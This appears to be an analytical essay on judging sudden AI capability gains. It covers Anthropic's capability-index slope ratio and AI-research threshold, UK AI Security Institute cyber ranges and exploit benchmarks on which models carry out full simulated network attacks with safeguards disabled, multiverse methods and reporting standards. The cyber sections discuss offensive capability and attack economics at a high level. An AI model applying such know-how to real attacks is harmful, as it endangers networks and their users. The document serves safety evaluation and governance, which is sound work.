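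Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is which benchmarks to include, because another reasonable set could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It used the benchmarks it regularly tracks, which it acknowledges is itself a selection. Most of them are too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score is less certain than those of earlier models. The error bars come from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. They show how much the score depends on particular benchmarks in Anthropic's set, but not what score a different set would give.

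### Anthropic's AI research threshold

A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic later specified as within a factor of five. It also crosses the threshold if it dramatically accelerates AI progress by automating AI research. Anthropic gives the example of doubling the pace, which it also describes as compressing two years of progress into one.

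The slope ratio measures acceleration from any cause, including more staff or computing power. Anthropic therefore treats it as a way to rule the threshold out. If the ratio is below 2, AI cannot have doubled the rate of progress, but a higher ratio doesn't show that AI was the cause. The choice of breakpoint can change the conclusion. A break at Opus 4.5 gives a ratio of 1.86, which would just about rule out a doubling, while a break at Opus 4.6 gives 4.28, which calls for an investigation.

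Anthropic did investigate, and gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not caused a doubling:

- Staff who worked on the advances behind the gain said that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, and also the hardest to substantiate publicly because the details of the research are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information.
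- A rise in the trend up to Mythos Preview could only reflect help from earlier models. Mythos Preview's own effect on research would show up in its successors.
- Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Research also needs computing power, so Anthropic estimates that overall progress sped up by less than a factor of 2.
- Early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own turned out to be exaggerated.

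The productivity argument also depends on how the analyst models the link between productivity and the pace of progress. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity uplift it observed. If the pace grows as a power of productivity, that estimate implies an exponent of about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift would multiply the pace by about 1.3. With an exponent of 0.4, the same uplift would multiply it by 1.7, and an uplift of less than sixfold would double it.

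The decision rested mainly on Anthropic staff's extensive use of Mythos Preview in their daily work, rather than on any of this evidence. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer judged that the model was not close to replacing staff, especially senior staff. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic's automated research tasks no longer helped with this judgment, because recent models had passed the human thresholds on nearly all of them.

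Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. This seems a reasonable use of a ratio that can be anywhere from 1.86 to 4.3, but it means outsiders cannot check the evidence that mattered most.

### Later models and the trend

Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above the old trend line, within the margin of error, and Opus 4.8 was also on trend. Neither changed the slope ratio, because both scored below Mythos Preview and so did not count as frontier models. Under this rule, the ratio can change only when a new model sets a record or Anthropic refits the index, no matter how many lower-scoring models fall on the old trend.

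The order of release matters too. If Opus 4.7 had come out the day before Mythos Preview, it would have counted as a record-setter, and the rough calculation above would have given a ratio of about 2.6 instead of 3.6. The rule is reasonable because the danger depends on a developer's best model, but it makes a trend break slow to disappear from the record.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported an AECI score of 162.1 for Claude Opus 5, with a 95% interval of 158.0 to 167.3. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, scored 161.3. Opus 5 was the first Opus-class model to score above the old trend. Anthropic did not interpret this as a further change in slope, though it called the picture inconclusive.

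These scores allow a rough test of the April slopes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the AECI scale. A line rising 13.6 points a year from there reaches about 154 in April 2026, which puts Mythos Preview at about 160. The table extends each slope from that point.

| Slope from April 2026 | Expected on 9 June | Expected on 24 July |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6 points a year (old trend) | 162 | 164 |
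| 28.8 (break at Opus 4.5) | 165 | 169 |
| 67.4 (break at Opus 4.6) | 172 | 180 |
| Reported score | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4), Mythos 5 | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3), Opus 5 |

The steepest slope gives scores that are far too high for both models. The middle slope gives scores just inside the first interval and just outside the second, while the old trend fits both. Mythos Preview therefore looks more like a jump followed by ordinary progress than the start of a steeper trend. This test is weak, because Anthropic refits all scores with each update and Opus 5 is not in the company's most capable class of models.

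Analysts also have to decide what counts as a record. Opus 5's score was the highest Anthropic had measured, so by the wording of the April rule it advanced the frontier. Anthropic treated it as a non-frontier model because its lead over Mythos 5 was far smaller than the margin of error. That choice is statistically sensible, but including Opus 5 would probably have lowered the slope ratio, since it added less than a point in six weeks.

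Anthropic again found that the research threshold had not been reached. By its internal measures, AI sped up engineering more than research judgement, and staff use of AI did not change suddenly when Opus 5 became available.

### First successes in simulated cyberattacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent must carry out an attack from start to finish. According to its December report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models completed the hardest range in every finished run, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

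According to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the Institute designed the Zero Energy network to be secure and did not deliberately leave a way in. It switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

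Luck cannot plausibly explain this difference. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its true rate was probably below 22%.

The difference in underlying skill could still be modest. The Last Ones, an easier range, has 32 steps. If Zero Energy also had 32 steps, each with the same independent chance of success, raising that chance from 95% to 99.5% would raise the completion rate from 19% to 85%. Alternatively, one obstacle may have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol every time, and the newer models may have learned to overcome it. The completion rate would be the same in both cases.

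*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on other tasks. These are FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware; CyScenarioBench, which tests whole multi-stage operations; and single-skill tasks in three areas.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
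| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Single-skill tasks, first area | 94% | 100% |
| Single-skill tasks, second area | 85% | 100% |
| Single-skill tasks, third area | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on every test except Elite, which was too hard for both models, so the improvement is real and fairly broad. But its size depends almost entirely on the test, ranging from 100 points on Zero Energy to 32 on CyScenarioBench and 1 on one set of single-skill tasks. The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones.

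The date of a first success also depends on when somebody builds the test. The Institute created Zero Energy after April 2026, so models released before the test existed could not be tested on it at release. The Institute has so far reported results for three models, all from OpenAI. Those results are enough to show a large gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors, but not to draw a capability curve.

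### Steps reached and partial success

Counting completed steps makes the gain look more gradual. In April, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that the Institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finished 30% of the time would average about 18 steps over all its attempts. With only ten attempts, the actual average of 22 is compatible with that, so the result could have occurred without a sudden new skill.

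GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish the range, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. The Institute's April report had given Mythos Preview 73%, so which model ranks higher depends on which Mythos Preview score the analyst uses.

By July, Opus 5 could finish The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. The Institute's results for two harder ranges, published by Anthropic, show that the same models can rank differently depending on the measure.

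| Range | Completed | Furthest step | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life (a company network with basic defences) | No model | Opus 5, at 22 of 23, with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at 21 | Opus 5 behind both Mythos models |
| Cooling Tower (an industrial control system) | Only Mythos Preview, in 3 of 10 attempts | | Mythos Preview first, ahead of Opus 5, with Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 lower |

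On Doing Life, the three models tie on completion, while Opus 5 leads on best attempt but trails on average. An analyst could truthfully report any of these as the result.

The Cooling Tower result is a first success that later models did not repeat. An early version of Mythos Preview had also failed to complete it. If two equally able models made ten attempts each and succeeded three times between them, the chance that all three successes came from the first model would be about one in ten. Mythos Preview's three completions therefore show that success is possible, but they are weak evidence that it is better than a model with none.

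Partial credit can measure a different ability from full credit. In one of Anthropic's tests, each model tries 250 times to exploit known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser with some of its defences removed.

| Model | Full exploit | At least partial control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.4% | 87.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.4% | 90.0% |

Opus 5 is almost level with Mythos 5 on the partial measure but 36 points behind on the full one. Anthropic says this is because the two models are similarly good at finding vulnerabilities, but Mythos 5 is much better at turning them into working exploits. If so, the 36-point gap reflects a real difference in skill that partial credit hides.

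The test provides less independent evidence than the number of attempts suggests. When Anthropic ran it on Mythos Preview, almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, whichever flaw the model started from. Removing those two raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score, apparently because it then explored others it could exploit.

ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points for progress towards an exploit, shows a similar contrast. Opus 5 averaged 10.1 points and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.6, a ratio of less than 2. Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits and Opus 4.8 produced 2, a ratio of about 50. (The counts of complete exploits include a second set of runs.)

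### Epoch's cyber index

A composite index depends less on any one range. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a version of the ECI built from about 15 cyber benchmarks puts Mythos Preview roughly 7 months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). Mythos Preview is ahead of the trend even at the low end of its interval, but the two intervals overlap, so the index alone does not show how far apart the models are.

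Several choices affect the result. Epoch scored the Institute's ranges by the average number of steps completed, not by completions of the whole range. It had no average for Mythos Preview's attempts on Cooling Tower, so it left out those attempts, which included the only completions of that range. Some benchmarks count a single attempt and others the best of 8, 12 or 16. Epoch treated 65% as the highest possible score on ExploitGym, a set of known software flaws, because many of the flaws probably cannot be exploited in the required way. It found similar results with any ceiling of 50% or more.

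Two other choices explain why some observers saw no leap. Some had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as capable as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. Many of the first comparisons also used benchmarks on which both models already scored near the maximum. The gap became clear only with newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

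Epoch's conclusion applies more to developing exploits than to finding vulnerabilities. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The timing suggests that Mythos Preview was responsible, but Anthropic had also just begun offering partners up to $100 million in credits to look for vulnerabilities, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

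The Institute also tracks cyber time horizons. Its estimate of their doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Both estimates predate Mythos Preview, so cyber progress was already faster than expected before the first model completed a range.

### Which measure fits the threat

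OpenAI defines its Critical level of cyber capability partly as the ability to carry out novel attacks from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Under this definition, the right measure is whether a model completes the whole attack. An attack that stops one step short of its objective may do little damage, and a score of 31 steps out of 32 would overstate the danger.

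The completion rate needed for a serious threat depends on what happens after a failure. An attacker who can keep trying without being noticed needs only a low rate. At 10% per attempt, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy cost an estimated $50, so repeated attempts could be affordable. But a real security team might respond to the first failure, and then success on the first attempt would matter most. The AI Security Institute says its ranges lack active defenders and do not penalise an agent for setting off alerts, so results on them don't measure how much a failed attempt would set back a real attacker.

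To forecast the next success, evaluators need a measure of partial progress. Before any model had finished Doing Life, three had reached step 21 or 22 of 23, a sign that a first completion might be close even though the completion rate was still zero. The average number of steps completed is a better guide than the furthest step reached, which tends to rise with the number of attempts. Partial progress is harder to measure on Zero Energy, because a network without a planted route has no fixed list of steps to count. Evaluators would have to agree on milestones, such as gaining control of a particular system, before running the test.

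## How multiverse and specification-curve analysis work

Epoch's grid of trend curves and METR's alternative fits each varied some analyst choices and held the others fixed. A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of the choices under examination and reports every result. The method comes from psychology, where many published findings failed to replicate in the 2010s and researchers began to ask how much a result depended on the analyst's choices.

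### One data set, many answers

Gelman and Loken argued in *The garden of forking paths* (2013) that multiple comparisons can produce false positives even when a researcher runs only one test, if the details of that test depend on the data. Suppose a researcher, after seeing the data, runs only the more promising of two independent tests. The chance of a false positive can then be nearly 10% instead of 5%.

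Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) measured how much independent analyses of the same data can differ. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, 29 teams with 61 analysts tested whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, which means slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, which means almost three times the odds, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables.

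Recruiting dozens of teams takes a lot of resources, and they may still overlook reasonable analyses. A single team can instead list the choices and run the combinations.

### Listing the choices and removing bad combinations

Steegen and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "multiverse analysis" with a reanalysis of two studies of women's religious and political attitudes. The original researchers had reported that the effect of fertility on these attitudes depended on whether a woman was single. Steegen's team found five choices in how they had prepared the data, and took alternatives from the same researchers' other papers where possible. For the first study, with 275 women, the options were:

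- five definitions of the high- and low-fertility days
- two ways to estimate when the next menstrual period would start
- three ways to decide who counted as single
- three rules on excluding women with irregular cycles
- two rules on excluding women who were unsure of their dates.

Multiplying these gives 180 combinations. Sixty were inconsistent because they used a woman's self-reported cycle length for one step and a calculated length for another. Removing them left 120.

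The original analysis of religiosity in this study had a p-value of 0.012, below the 0.05 threshold that researchers usually use for significance. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect. Only 7 of the 120 combinations were significant, about as many as chance alone would produce on average. In the second study, 88 of the 210 combinations were significant.

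The results also showed which choices mattered. Many of the results depended on how the analyst classified women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner", an answer that could describe someone single or someone in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed that choice and cut the first multiverse from 120 combinations to 40. Registering an analysis in advance stops researchers from choosing after they see the data, but readers still don't learn what the other options would have given.

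*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) sets stricter conditions for including a specification, which is one complete set of choices. Each specification must fit the theory, be statistically valid and not duplicate another. For example, an analyst who has already used log(x + 1) need not add log(x + 1.1). *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for several disciplines, adds that analysts should judge whole combinations as well as single options. Removing outliers aggressively and fitting a complex model may each be reasonable, but doing both with a small sample can give unstable results.

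### Displaying and testing the whole set

Simonsohn and colleagues tried their method on a paper claiming that hurricanes with feminine names cause more deaths because people take them less seriously. Four published critiques had each proposed a different way to analyse the data. Simonsohn's team varied which storms to include, how to measure femininity, which regression to use, what to control for and what exactly the theory predicted. Combining these choices gave 1,728 specifications.

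The upper panel of a specification curve plots the estimates from smallest to largest. The lower panel marks the choices that produced each estimate, so a reader can see whether any option clusters at one end. The hurricane estimates ran from 1 fewer death to 12 more for a feminine name. Most were positive, but only 37 gave statistically significant support to the claim, fewer than the 43 or so that chance would produce on average if every test were well calibrated. Changing almost any arbitrary choice made the original result nonsignificant, even if one sided with the original researchers on the points their critics disputed.

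Counting significant results is not a proper test, however, because the specifications share the same data. If one is significant by luck, many others probably will be too. Simonsohn and colleagues solve this by creating data in which the effect cannot exist. They shuffle the names among the hurricanes, run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data, and repeat this many times to see whether the real curve is unusual compared with the shuffled ones. In a study of birth order and personality, about 10% of specifications were significant. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Run All the Models! Dealing With Data Analytic Flexibility*, the researchers compared their curve with curves from 500 shuffled data sets to see whether 10% was more than they would expect by chance. A software guide on R-universe, a site for packages in the statistics language R, plots the real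 curve against the middle and outer percentiles of the simulated ones.

The joint test can also be reliable when the individual tests are not. The supplement to the published version of *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) describes a simulation with five regressions whose assumptions did not hold. Each regression gave a false positive more than 40% of the time, while the joint test did so about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

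### A multiverse for an emergence claim

Schaeffer and colleagues varied the metric and the number of questions separately when they re-examined GPT-3's arithmetic. A multiverse analysis would vary such choices together. The following design illustrates this with invented models.

Five models must each produce a five-token answer. Each model is four times the size of the previous one and trains on the same text, so training compute also rises fourfold from one model to the next. The analyst must make five choices.

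| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Metric | Exact match; share of tokens right; log-probability of the whole answer; at least one success in ten attempts |
| Summary of repeated training runs | Mean; median; best run |
| Horizontal axis | Compute on a logarithmic scale; compute on a linear scale; loss |
| Models | All five; all except the fourth |
| Rule for declaring a jump | One step makes up more than half of the total rise; the steepest step is at least three times as steep as the average |

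There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 specifications, but 48 are duplicates because the first rule doesn't use the horizontal axis and gives the same verdict for all three choices of axis.

The null hypothesis here is the sceptic's view that scale helps smoothly, so the analyst has to simulate answers from a smooth scaling law. Shuffling the sizes among the models would instead test whether scale has any effect, and nobody doubts that it does. In the simplest simulation, the loss per token halves with each model, from 1.6 to 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and errors are independent. For comparison, a second family has a real break, with losses of 1.6, 1.5, 1.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows how many specifications show a jump if every training run performs exactly as the formulas predict.

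| Metric | Smooth law | Real break |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (36 specifications) | 21 | 24 |
| Share of tokens right (36) | 6 | 24 |
| Log-probability of the whole answer (36) | 24 | 27 |
| At least one success in ten attempts (36) | 24 | 24 |
| All (144) | 75 | 99 |

More than half of the specifications show a jump where there is none. With exact match, the final step makes up 39% of the total rise when all five models are included, but 78% when the fourth is left out. Log-probability is a continuous metric, yet 53% of its rise comes between the two smallest models, which hardly ever answer correctly. On a linear compute axis, the slope rule produces a jump under every metric because the small models are squeezed together at the left.

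In this example, smooth progress leads 75 of 144 defensible analyses to find a jump, a result that would sound like fairly strong evidence of one. The total is also poor at detecting a real break. Without the duplicates, 45 of 96 analyses find a jump in the smooth family and 51 of 96 find one in the family with a real break. The share of tokens right separates the two families far better than any other metric here. An analyst could discover this by simulation and choose a better test statistic before looking at the real results.

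A full test would add the randomness that the table leaves out:

1. Fit a smooth law to the real models' losses.
2. Simulate answers from it, with the same number of questions and training runs as in the real test and realistic differences between runs.
3. Run all the specifications and count the jumps.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and see how often the simulated count is at least as high as the real one.

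If that happened in 30 of the 1,000 simulations, the p-value would be about 0.03. This would be evidence against the simulated law as a whole, including its assumption that errors are independent. The analyst would still have to rule out both clustered errors and a smooth law of a different shape before concluding that the ability had jumped.

### Uses in machine learning and social science

Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) brought the method to machine learning in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*. Settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, can take any value in a range, so nobody can run every combination. Bell's team trained models at selected settings and used a statistical model to estimate the results in between. Each new specification requires a new experiment, whereas in Steegen's approach it requires only another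 analysis of the same data.

One multiverse analysis first examined a dispute over whether Adam, a popular optimiser, was worse than a simpler one, SGD with momentum. Optimisers are the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. On one image-recognition task, SGD did better over a wide middle range of learning rates, while Adam did better at low rates and perhaps at very high ones. The learning rate explained about 99% of the variation in the performance difference, so two researchers who tested different rates could have reached opposite conclusions in good faith.

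Their second case was batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each update. Several researchers had found that large batches made models perform worse on new data. Bell's team found that accuracy held up as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. The evidence for this interaction is modest. Their statistical comparison favoured it by only about 1.7 to 1, or 3 to 1 without a data set on which training had failed. They also excluded more than half of their 224 training runs, mostly because the models had not learned the training data well enough.

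*Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to three computational social science studies. The largest multiverse had 960 combinations. The original researchers had used a language model to find signs of "communion", or warmth towards others, in German politicians' public statements, and reported that it was more common among politicians from left-leaning parties. Linde and colleagues varied the language model, the prompt and the sample of sentences, among other things, and tried older text classifiers.

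Most estimates were in the same direction as the original, but their size depended on the choice of model. When the sample had equal numbers of sentences from each party, most estimates were compatible with no effect. One fine-tuned model gave no result in 36 cases, and the language model Teuken failed to classify more than half of the sentences in every specification. An analyst who reported only the successful runs would hide these failures, which were unevenly spread among the parties and so could bias the comparison as well as make it less precise.

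In another of the three studies, on friendships between schoolchildren, only 47 of 324 combinations supported one of the original hypotheses. Of those 47, 41 measured the similarity between two children by the absolute difference in their scores, and 6 used the squared difference. But the number of classrooms analyzed also varied, from 3 to 12, and smaller samples make significant results less likely. Some of the other 277 results may therefore reflect a lack of data more than disagreement about the answer.

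In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude agents independently test six hypotheses about a stock-market fund. The agents disagreed, often because of a single choice. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found it had grown by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found it had fallen by 4.6%. Written reviews from other agents hardly reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents five highly rated reports reduced it sharply, but mostly because they copied the reports' methods.

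Gao and Xiao therefore gave agents separate jobs for the main study. One agent listed the possible choices, another rejected the invalid ones, a third ran the combinations and a fourth checked the code. They applied this system to ten published business and economics papers and obtained 1,755 estimates, at a cost of $28 to $96 per paper. They counted a specification as supporting a paper if its estimate had the published sign and was significant under a method chosen beforehand. The share of specifications that supported a paper ranged from zero, in two papers, to 78% for one outcome in another paper. The direction of an effect was usually more stable across specifications than its significance.

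The checking was necessary because reviewing agents found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy, and about 40 other major problems. The low support rates don't mean that the papers were wrong. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their measure counts every specification once, however similar it is to the others, and that researchers may reasonably disagree about which specifications a paper needed to pass.

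### Specifications that answer different questions

Gelman helped write the 2016 multiverse paper but has since become cautious about how people use the method. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman say the method is valuable for criticism and reflection but warn against taking it too seriously as a way to settle questions. If the specifications estimate different quantities, there is no reason to expect them all to give the same answer. They cite a political science paper that presented a multiverse of 3.6 billion specifications and reported widely varying results. Auspurg, a critic, found that much of the variation came from models that were no longer justified once one had settled on a clear question.

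In *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026) require all specifications to estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones, so that an analyst can interpret the distance between the results.

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) proposed a way to decide which options belong in the same multiverse. As Linde and colleagues describe it, equally good options belong together. If one option is better, or the options answer different questions, the analyst should drop the inferior ones or run separate analyses. The analyst should also run separate analyses when the status of a choice is unclear. Linde and colleagues followed this advice by splitting their 960 combinations into two groups, one for each statistical model.

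Few of the choices in the emergence design are interchangeable by this standard. Exact match and the share of correct tokens measure different things, as do the mean and the best of several training runs. Leaving out the fourth model is worse than including it, unless its results are unavailable or not comparable. An analyst who wants to know whether an ability jumped should therefore define the ability first and run a much smaller multiverse.

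Rohrer and colleagues accept specifications with different targets when the purpose is to show what researchers could plausibly have reported. A critic can therefore use all 144 combinations together to show how easily a claimant could have found a jump, but not to determine whether there was one.

### Counting specifications as votes

The percentage of specifications that show a result depends on which options the analyst listed, so a result that appears in 80% of them is not necessarily 80% likely to be right. Rohrer and colleagues call this misreading an "illusion of probability", a term they take from earlier work on charts. Linde and colleagues imagine removing one unremarkable data point from a billion, then repeating this with a different point each time to produce a million nearly identical specifications, which would give an impression of great robustness. In the emergence design,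 duplicate specifications alone raise the share of jumps from 53% to 69% in the family with a real break.

One alternative is to treat every result from a justified specification as possible, regardless of how many specifications produce it. But a single poor specification can then considerably widen the range of possible answers. Rohrer and colleagues doubt that many readers will find this approach attractive, because it seldom gives a clear conclusion.

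The way results are displayed can make the mistake more or less likely. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, object that a density plot shows only how often each estimate occurs, not which choices produced it. A specification curve shows the choices but becomes unreadable with 1,728 specifications. They propose a decision tree that includes only the choices that matter most. For an emergence claim, such a tree might show that jumps appear only under exact-match scoring and only when one model is missing, which is more informative than the percentage of specifications that show a jump.

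### Who chooses the list

A multiverse reduces the room for selective reporting, but analysts still have to choose which analyses to include. Orben and Przybylski analysed three data sets on teenagers' well-being and their use of digital technology, and concluded that any link was small. Twenge and colleagues disagreed with some of their choices, built a different multiverse from the same data and found a substantial negative link between social media use and well-being among girls. The results differed partly because the first team looked at digital technology in general and the second at social media in particular.

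Steegen and colleagues anticipated this objection. They agreed that the list is subjective, but argued that reporting one arbitrary combination is much more misleading. Simonsohn and colleagues add that publishing full sets of specifications helps show where researchers disagree. If two researchers accept the same specifications but report different ones, their curves will look alike. If the curves differ because the researchers accept different specifications, they can argue about the reasons. Linde and colleagues recommend having independent experts review the list before anyone runs the analyses.

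These are good replies to the claim that a multiverse is no better than a single analysis, but they don't remove the risk that everyone involved overlooks the same option. All 150 agents in Gao and Xiao's first experiment estimated a trend with the same basic type of regression. None used a method based on relative changes, which 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study of similar questions. The instructions may have encouraged this, but the agents' habits also differed by model. 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet chose one family of statistics to measure market efficiency, while every agent running Claude Opus chose another. Using several models to draw up the list would probably broaden it, though it could still miss a method that none of them tends to use.

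## Should capability reports be required to show many analyses?

Researchers choose to run multiverse analyses. Whether AI developers should be required to run them is a separate question, because a requirement would take up staff time and developers could comply without helping anyone.

### The case for a requirement

The argument has four premises:

1. Defensible analyses can disagree about whether an ability arrived suddenly.
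2. A reader who sees only one analysis can't tell whether the others would disagree.
3. Developers can often run the others cheaply on outputs they have already stored.
4. Safety decisions depend on these claims.

There is good support for the claim that analyses disagree. Anthropic's slope ratio for Mythos Preview, for example, more than doubled with a change of breakpoint. A simpler case involves the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a version with one right answer per question, and o3 tied with an earlier model, o1, at 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later tested both models on the version it recommends, where a model must pick out every correct option. As Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, o3 then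 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. There was no progress on one version and a gain of about a quarter on the other. (The sets of questions also differed slightly.)

OpenAI said which version it had used, but a reader of its report could not have known that the choice hid a difference between the models. Outside data only partly solves this problem. Google DeepMind's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not include human experts' scores. Reed and colleagues added them and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests. But they note that the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had.

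The argument that extra analyses cost little holds for only some choices. With stored outputs, an analyst can change the pass mark, the average, the fitted curve, the breakpoint or the set of models, and often the metric. Changing the prompt, the answer format or the model's tools requires new runs. For example, re-scoring o3's single-choice answers could not have revealed the 9-point gap. Gao and Xiao's agents reanalysed whole papers for under $100 each, but people still have to check such results, which costs more than the computing, and safety teams often work to tight release schedules.

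It is less clear how much decisions depend on claims of suddenness. Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview rested mainly on its staff's experience with the model, but some rules give scores a direct role. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer has fewer duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. If o1 were the earlier model and the virology test the only benchmark, o3 would meet this condition on one version of the test and probably fail it on the other.

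Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) similarly makes compulsory outside review depend partly on the company's own estimate of how much a model could speed up AI progress. It requires outside review of a risk report if the report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

Together, the premises support requiring alternative analyses only when a safety decision depends on the claim and the analyst's choice could plausibly change the answer. This is a narrower requirement than a full multiverse analysis.

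### What current rules and standards ask for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up the most detailed reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts. Its 28 criteria cover benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under the standard, developers should report the scoring method, a margin of error and the number of runs, and justify choices such as reporting the maximum score instead of the mean. They should also state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, whether they registered this in advance, and how they expect performance to change over the next three to six months.

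None of STREAM's 28 criteria requires a second analysis of the same outputs, although McCaslin and colleagues warn that scoring methods can give radically different results and that evaluators could choose a favourable one. The closest criterion to a sensitivity analysis, which checks whether a result survives a change of method, covers alternative testing conditions. Under it, developers should report results with different safeguards or tools, for instance, or state that they did not test this, but these changes produce new outputs to analyse.

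Developers do not yet fully meet even the existing criteria. Reed and colleagues compared STREAM with three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, at least one report fully met 8 and at least one partly met another 8. No report met the other 7, which include stating concretely what would have falsified the conclusions.

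The EU code is an optional way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers who sign the code must give the EU's AI Office all relevant evaluation results, explain how they scored them and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. They must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for the model's safety would no longer hold.

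Neither these reporting duties nor the code's section on rigorous evaluation requires a sensitivity analysis. Evaluations must have internal validity, meaning they are accurate and free of methodological flaws. The glossary lists rerunning a test under different conditions as one way to show this, but a developer could instead point to a large sample or another item on the list. The wording does not clearly require a safety case that depends on one scoring rule to disclose that dependence as a condition, though a strict reader might argue that it does.

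Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires a risk report every three to six months. Version 3.0 lists what a report must contain, including evaluation results and the reasoning behind the company's conclusions. Alternative analyses are not on the list, so Anthropic did more than the list required when it published slope ratios for several breakpoints. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July, still has sections on the contents of risk reports and on external review.

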